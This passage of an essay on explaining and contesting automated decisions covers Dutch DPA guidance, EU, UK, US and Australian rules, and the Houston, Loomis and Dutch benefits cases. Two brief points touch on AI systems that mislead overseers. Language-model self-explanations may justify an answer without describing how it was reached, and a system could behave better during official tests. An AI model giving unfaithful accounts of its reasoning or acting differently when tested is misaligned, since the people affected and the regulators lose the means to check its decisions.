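The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has gone furthest in applying the judgment to particular techniques. It published draft guidance on 21 April 2026, summarised in Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). The authority interprets "logic" broadly, to mean mainly the relationship between a person's data and the decision.

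It distinguishes between a general and a specific explanation. An organisation must always provide the general one, usually before the decision, for example on the application form. This explanation covers the kinds of data the organisation may use and how much weight the factors carry overall. The organisation must explain a specific decision when the person it affects asks. This explanation includes the data that counted as factors, the weights and intermediate steps in that person's case, and how the data relate to the outcome. According to PPC Land, the organisation normally has a month to answer, and up to two more if the request is complex.

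The refused applicant therefore has to know that she can ask for an explanation. PPC Land reports a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents in which nearly two in five did not know of their right to human intervention in automated decisions. That right is different from the right to an explanation, but people unaware of one may well be unaware of the other.

The draft recommends explaining a decision in layers. The first layer states the decision, its consequences, the person's rights and the data that mattered most, and later layers give further details for those who want them. The draft's example of what to avoid is a letter telling an applicant that she was rejected because she "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1".

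The authority cites an Amsterdam court that found words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation. This is a problem for surrogates, because an honest description of an approximation has to express some doubt. A lender can express that doubt in definite terms by giving a number, as in "This rule gives the same answer as our model for 96 of every 100 applicants".

The draft then sorts models by how easily an organisation can explain them. "Insightful" models include small regressions, small decision trees and systems with few rules. They are linear, have few interacting factors, and each input always moves the output in the same direction. The authority's example is a formula that prices a house in Groningen at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre. The loan formula has only three inputs, and each always moves the output in the same direction, but the last term makes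 the formula not quite linear.

For more complex models, the authority discusses counterfactuals and attributions such as SHAP and LIME. It cites a study that found no current technique explains a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it, so organisations may have to add information. It sees no adequate technique yet for opaque models, such as large neural networks. Before using such a model, an organisation must establish whether it can explain the model's decisions. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) concludes that organisations with opaque models are unlikely to meet their obligations.

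The authority's view is stricter than the CJEU's judgment, which did not limit paragraph 62 to simple models. If the inputs are separate entries on a form, a lender can check a counterfactual for a large neural network in the same way as for a formula. The authority's view is more convincing for a language model that reads a letter, because the lender cannot list everything in the letter that might have affected the answer.

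The draft rejects self-explanation by language models altogether, on the grounds that a model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training. Suppose a model answers that the square root of 9 is 3 and explains that 3 times 3 is 9. This explanation justifies the answer but doesn't describe how the model produced it. The draft's conclusion fits the hiring results, but its argument is a little too sweeping, since the best model in Young's tests usually acknowledged the hint that had changed its answer. Even so, an applicant cannot tell whether the explanation in her letter is accurate.

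An organisation may limit an explanation to protect a trade secret or to prevent people from gaming the system, but it needs more than a general concern to do so, and it must not withhold the explanation entirely. It must tell the person that it has left something out and why.

The consultation closed on 26 May 2026. In CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a notice for a conference workshop that month, the authority said it would publish the guidance later in the year. The published version may differ from the draft.

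The authority's other work suggests that many organisations fall far short of this standard. In October 2026 it reported on 29 debt collection agencies, some of which use AI and information from social media to estimate whether people can pay. According to Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026), the authority found that some of the agencies' decisions were fully automated and that agencies often did not know which rules applied. It wants agencies to explain clearly to debtors how they use algorithms. The industry association supported this aim but said it could not yet judge whether the sample reflected its members' practice.

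### Duties in other laws

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 does not. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. A person whom the decision significantly and adversely affects can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a loan officer made the final decision, as at the lender whose reviewers approve every refusal. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The EU has postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2027, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it is debatable whether the postponement covers it.

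The European Commission has proposed replacing Article 22 with a set of conditions for automated decisions, as part of a package called the digital omnibus. PPC Land reports that the Dutch government objected to parts of the package as a threat to core principles of data protection, and that the negotiations were still contested in April 2026. If the proposal became law, the CJEU's reading of Article 22 as a prohibition would matter much less, but its reading of Article 15 might still apply.

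The United Kingdom has already loosened its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may automate most significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. British courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet judgment but need not follow it, because the CJEU decided the case after the UK left the EU.

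Australia's new duty is closer to the Dutch authority's general explanation. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make, or substantially help make, and what kinds of personal information the programs use to do so. A refused applicant cannot learn anything about her own case from these general descriptions.

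Under California's rules, from 1 January 2027, a business that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement with an automated tool in a significant decision about a person must, on request, explain the tool's logic and the outcome for that person. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have entitled people to know the principal reasons for an adverse decision and how far an AI system had contributed to it. The legislature postponed the law before it took effect, then took up the subject again in 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189.

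Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give each refused applicant individual reasons, whether or not a machine makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender must state the specific principal reasons for a refusal, and saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The reasons must be the ones that actually led to the refusal, a requirement much like the CJEU's. For scoring systems, the official commentary accepts several ways of finding these reasons, including comparing the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed or with all applicants.

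The two baselines can produce different letters. This example leaves out the formula's last term to keep the sums simple. The refused applicant has an income of 2.0 and loses 0.8 for missed payments. If the people who only just pass have an average income of 1.4 and lose an average of 0.4 for missed payments, she is 0.6 ahead of them on income and 0.4 behind on payments, so her letter would give her payment record as the reason. If all applicants together have an average income of 2.8 and lose an average of 0.6 for missed payments, she is 0.8 behind them on income and only 0.2 behind on payments, so the letter would put income first. The commentary permits either method, and the lender does not have to tell her which one it used.

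## Contesting a decision with an automated explanation or audit

An American lender can choose which comparison it uses to produce its stated reasons for refusing an applicant, who must then use those reasons to decide whether and how to challenge the refusal. Challenging a decision differs from seeking recourse, which means finding a change that would get the applicant approved next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that people who seek recourse accept the decision as correct, while people who contest it believe it is wrong and need evidence to overturn it.

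### Five grounds and the evidence for each

| Ground | Evidence the refused applicant needs | What an explanation of her refusal supplies | What an audit of the whole model supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | Proof of the correct entry, and the model's output for the corrected file | The data used, and whether the entry mattered | Nothing about her entry |
| Wrong inference from correct data | Repayment records of people like her | Very little | The size of the error, if the auditor has repayment records |
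| Unlawful or discriminatory rule | Use of a forbidden input, or unjustified effects on a protected group | Whether the input changed her result | Effects on groups |
| Unusual case | A relevant fact that the model does not use | A list of inputs, from which she can see what is missing | Nothing about her case |
| Faulty procedure | Logs, notices and records of human review | Nothing | Nothing, unless the audit covers the logs |

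Explanations help most when a decision was based on wrong data. If the missed payment belongs to someone with the same name, the applicant can spot it in a list of the data the lender used. Her bank statements prove the mistake, and a rerun with the entry corrected gives a score of 1.0. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a lender could resist this evidence only by questioning its own model. They want applicants to have "what-if" access, which would let them submit a limited number of altered files and see the outputs.

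An applicant with unusual circumstances may have reason to contest a decision even when the data and the model are both fine. Suppose the applicant has signed a contract for a better-paid job that starts next month, and the model has no input for future income. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends that people affected by government systems have a right to present relevant facts that the system leaves out. For example, if the law makes a disability benefit depend on "medical necessity", applicants should be able to prove it using factors that are not in the model.

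*Explaining and Contesting Judicial Profiling Systems* (Metikoš, 2024) lists similar grounds for people whom a court profiles, for example by scoring their risk of reoffending. They can dispute the factors, the data, the patterns the system found, or the weight it gave each factor. An applicant could accept that a missed payment matters and still argue that subtracting 1.3 for it is too much. She would need the repayment records of many other newcomers to show this, and no explanation of her own refusal contains them.

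### What an explanation proves about a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanations never give sufficient grounds for overturning a decision. Suppose LIME shows a loan applicant that asking for a larger loan would raise her chance of approval. She may be right to find this absurd, but it proves at most that the model is wrong about some applications similar to hers, and most models are wrong about some cases.

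Counterfactuals have the same weakness. The lender would approve the applicant with an income of 2.30 and refuse her with 2.29, and any lender with a threshold produces such pairs. If people that similar deserve the same answer, one of the two answers must be wrong, but she cannot tell which.

The argument is convincing when a decision rests on a wrong inference, but it does not cover unlawful rules, because Freiesleben and colleagues set aside disputes about the decision-maker's own norms. If changing only an applicant's race reverses a refusal, she has strong evidence of discrimination, even if the model predicts repayment accurately.

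For wrong inferences they propose a different kind of evidence, called predictive multiplicity. Suppose the lender trains its model 100 times, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point. All 100 versions are equally accurate overall, but 70 refuse the applicant and 30 approve her. If she deserves approval, 70 versions are wrong about her, and if she deserves refusal, 30 are. The chance that a version picked at random is wrong about her is therefore at least

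θ = min(share that approve, share that refuse) = 0.30

A decision is "wrong" here if it differs from the one her true probability of repayment would justify. A 30% chance of error is a good reason for a person to reopen the file, but it doesn't prove that she should get the loan, since most versions still refuse her. She can't calculate this figure herself without the training data, so Freiesleben and colleagues want organisations to report it to each person.

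### The refused applicant's challenge

Suppose the lender bases its letter to the applicant on an attribution that compares her with a baseline person. If that person has a higher income, no missed payments and a long stay at one address, the lender cites her missed payment as the main reason. She asks for the payment record and checks it against her bank statements. If the baseline is a settled person who also has one missed payment, the lender cites only her recent move. She argues that the lender should not use address data, perhaps because recent movers in its market are mostly immigrants.

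The choice of baseline can lead the applicant to make the weaker challenge, even when everything in the letter is true. Suppose the record of a missed payment is wrong, but the letter mentions only her move. She may spend months arguing about address data when correcting the record would have got her the loan. Now suppose the record is right and the stricter treatment of newcomers is unlawful, but the letter gives the missed payment as the reason. She checks the record, finds it correct and gives up.

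Even if she wins the argument about addresses, she might not get the loan. Deleting the last term of the lender's formula would raise her score to 0.2, but the lender would probably refit the formula without the address instead. The deduction for a missed payment would then be between 0.8 and 1.3, depending on what share of the people with missed payments are newcomers. She needs a deduction of 1.0 or less, so the lender would still refuse her if newcomers make up more than about 40% of that group and the rest of the formula stays the same.

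She should therefore not ask only for the main reason. She should ask for:

- every entry about her that the lender used, and where it came from
- her score, the threshold and the version of the model
- the model's output with each doubtful entry changed, alone and in combination
- the baseline, if the explanation uses one
- any audit of how the model treats newcomers with missed payments, and the repayment data that justify the difference
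- a reviewer who can consider facts outside the file and reverse the refusal

The first three items do not depend on a baseline, so the lender cannot steer her by choosing one. After the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, European applicants have a good claim to know which data the lender used, but the GDPR gives them no explicit right to see an audit.

### Houston's teachers

Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston school district in Texas rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. The program compared students' progress on standardised tests under each teacher with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error. A score below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. The school district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, according to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District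 Court for the Southern District of Texas. Education Week (2017) reports that the Houston Federation of Teachers sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers.

The district had given teachers a general description of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of the students linked to them. It did not give them the code or the calculations, and did not have these itself, because SAS treated them as trade secrets. Nobody at the district checked the scores. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than a teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores. The district could not have promptly corrected even a proven mistake, because each score depended on all the others. It would have had to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might have changed other teachers' ratings.

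The judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. An appeals court overturned the dismissals because the laboratory's samples no longer existed and the controllers could not have them retested. The judge held that teachers also had a right to test their scores. SAS could keep its secrets, but the district could not then use them to dismiss teachers.

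The judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure proceed without finally deciding it, but he rejected their claims that the scores were irrational, too vague or a breach of equal protection. One of the teachers' experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The surviving claim concerned the teachers' inability to check the calculation, and they did not have to prove that any score was wrong.

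The parties settled in October 2017. According to the union's announcement, which Ravitch (2017) reproduces in *Good news VAM is dead in Houston*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers could not independently test or challenge. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended the practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

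To verify one score, a teacher needed the method and everybody's test results. A better explanation would not have solved the teachers' problem, because even what-if queries about a teacher's own students might not have revealed a mistake in another teacher's data.

### A risk score at sentencing

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided the case of Eric Loomis, whom a trial judge had sentenced to six years in prison after considering his COMPAS scores. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the tool's scientific validity because its workings were secret, and that it improperly took gender into account.

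Loomis had more information than the Houston teachers. Midpage's summary of the case, *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, records the State's argument that he could point out inaccuracies because he had the report, with his scores and itemised answers. But he did not know how COMPAS weighted the answers. In a separate opinion in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, one justice adds that the court refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS.

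The court allowed judges to use the scores but set limits, which the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) quotes. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence to give. They must also give other factors that independently support the sentence, and any report with a COMPAS score must contain a written warning about its limitations. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

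In both American cases, the authorities argued or assumed that the score was only one factor among several. The Houston judge did not believe this, because the district had set targets for removing low-scoring teachers. The Wisconsin court tried to ensure it with a rule. That rule is hard to enforce because a judge who has seen a high score may sincerely believe that the other factors were enough to justify the decision. The written warning may make judges more cautious, but it does not help a defendant show that his own score is wrong.

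### Two Dutch cases

In April 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal ruled on requests from Uber and Ola drivers for information about automated decisions, including decisions to deactivate accounts for suspected fraud. Metikoš (2025), in *Dun & Bradstreet en het recht op een uitleg*, explains that the court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. The court was not convinced that Uber's staff had played more than a symbolic part in the deactivations, so Uber had to explain them.

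Uber argued that drivers could manipulate its fraud detection if they knew the main parameters. Both companies also relied on trade secrets and other people's privacy, without success. But in 2024 a court in The Hague accepted the manipulation argument from Bunq, a bank that feared customers would use an explanation to evade its fraud checks. This is a serious obstacle for someone whom a fraud detector has wrongly flagged, because a general description of the system will not help her find the mistake.

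In the far larger Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments, often over small administrative errors. It used a model to select applications for checks, and the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Parents who asked for their files sometimes received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

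No family could have discovered the nationality indicator from its own refusal. The regulator found the indicator because it could demand the authority's records. But much of the harm came from harsh rules and from officials who applied them harshly, which an audit of the model alone would have missed.

### Explanations, evidence and the success of challenges

There is little research on whether explanations make people more likely to challenge decisions or to win. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) comes closest, with a survey of 168 legal disputes about algorithms. Stewart recorded how good the organisation's explanation was and whether the challengers had obtained evidence about the system, such as its inputs, its outputs or comparable cases.

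Among the disputes that had ended, challengers with some evidence won 101 of 109, and those with none won one of 11. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Challengers with evidence won 94% of the time whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

These figures do not show that evidence causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they cannot prove, and judges may grant access more readily when a claim looks strong. The coding also favours the conclusion. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people who can do that are more likely to win anyway. Stewart gives Loomis as an example of someone without access, although according to the State he had his scores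 and answers. One person did all the coding, and two of the paper's tables give different counts, 11 and 13, for the cases without access that had ended.

The result for explanations is still worth taking seriously because it fits the Houston case, but four cases are very few. All the disputes had also reached a court, a regulator or another formal process. Explanations may mostly help people before that stage, when someone notices a wrong entry and the lender corrects it after a phone call.

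### Designing a right to contest

American proposals for regulating AI have focused on audits and risk assessments of whole systems. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals should also have a right to contest decisions, modelled on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. They believe the right should cover some decisions by private companies. To design it, they compare existing schemes, including the GDPR, copyright takedown notices and the American law on disputed credit card charges.

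The credit card scheme is attractive because the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount while the card issuer investigates. An applicant who is refused a loan, however, goes without the money until somebody corrects the decision, so a right to contest it is of little use to her unless the review has a short deadline.

Stewart proposes a right to query the model. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the person could ask to test altered versions of her file, up to 50 times, on the version of the model that decided her case. If changing an irrelevant detail reversed the outcome, the organisation would have to justify the difference. In Stewart's invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and her score rises from 0.42 to 0.71, past the threshold of 0.60. Because an organisation could make its system behave better during such tests, Stewart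 also wants unannounced official tests and logs that show whether the system handles test queries differently.

Metikoš focuses more on what happens before anyone contests a decision. He wants courts to make profiling systems "contestable by design", for example by documenting why developers chose each factor and by writing disclosure duties into contracts with suppliers. Loomis might have learned the weights if Wisconsin had bought COMPAS on such terms. Metikoš also warns against relying on the people a system profiles to fix it through their complaints.

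Metikoš would require an interpretable model only when external methods such as LIME cannot adequately explain a complex one. Rudin's stricter rule of starting with an interpretable model would be safer, and Metikoš comes close to it for predictions of reoffending.

### An automated audit as evidence

When American federal courts decide whether to admit expert evidence, they consider, among other things, whether others can test the method and how often it is wrong. Automated auditors have a known error rate only for a few kinds of model. With a programmed recheck, the auditor in Liu and Yang's stroke test flagged about 96% of flawed models and 25% of sound ones, so its flag multiplies the odds that a model is flawed by

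0.96 / 0.25 ≈ 3.8

A court would need other evidence putting the chance of a flaw at 21% or more before the flag could make a flaw more likely than not. Without the recheck, the flag multiplies the odds of a flaw by only 1.1, so the other evidence would have to put the chance at 48% or more.

A clean result from the same auditor would divide the odds of a flaw like the planted ones by about 19. That figure doesn't apply to smaller or different flaws, which may be what an applicant is complaining about, so the result may be a weaker defence for a lender than it looks.

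Courts should give little weight to an auditor's overall verdict and much more to specific claims that anyone can retest, such as the claim that the lender subtracts an extra 0.5 for a newcomer's missed payment. Once the court's expert has confirmed such a claim with a few queries, the auditor's error rate is no longer relevant to that claim.

By the time a court hears an appeal, the supplier of the auditing model may have withdrawn the version used, which makes the audit hard to reproduce. The party that relies on the audit should file every query and output, and the lender should keep the decision model. This solves most of the problem, because an expert can then repeat the queries years later without the original auditing model.

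By the Houston judge's reasoning, a lender should not be able to defend its model with an audit that the applicant's expert cannot test. A lender accused by a regulator should also be able to test the auditor used against it. The lender's expert could, for instance, run the auditor on a model known to be sound and count the false alarms.

### Unequal resources and collective challenges

Few refused applicants can pay an expert. In Stewart's survey, government agencies and well-funded public interest organisations obtained evidence in all 85 of their concluded cases. Metikoš expects that only the most determined and patient people will get explanations, because disputes over trade secrets will take so long. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment treated technical details as unhelpful because lay people cannot understand them. Metikoš criticises this reasoning because a computer scientist working for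 the applicant could understand them.

Cheap language models narrow this gap only slightly. A language model could compare the lender's letter with the applicant's bank statements, spot a contradiction and draft her request for data, but it could not audit the lender's model without a way to query it. With Stewart's 50 queries, she could check every claim in her letter and test a few suspicions of her own, but not measure a difference between groups, which can take hundreds of files from each.

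Applicants could achieve more by pooling their queries. With 50 queries each, just over 900 applicants could together test every pair among 300 yes/no inputs, if the rules let them all use the same file. A lender would object that applicants could also use the answers to copy its model. As a compromise, an accredited organisation could run the queries and publish only the faults.

Collective challenges are also better suited than individual challenges to faults in a rule. The Houston teachers had a union with more than 6,000 members, and the GDPR allows non-profit organisations to complain on people's behalf. But a ruling against the rule does not by itself give anyone a loan. If a court found that the lender subtracted too much for newcomers' missed payments, the lender should have to rerun its past refusals with the corrected formula and contact everyone whose result changed, including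 people who never complained.
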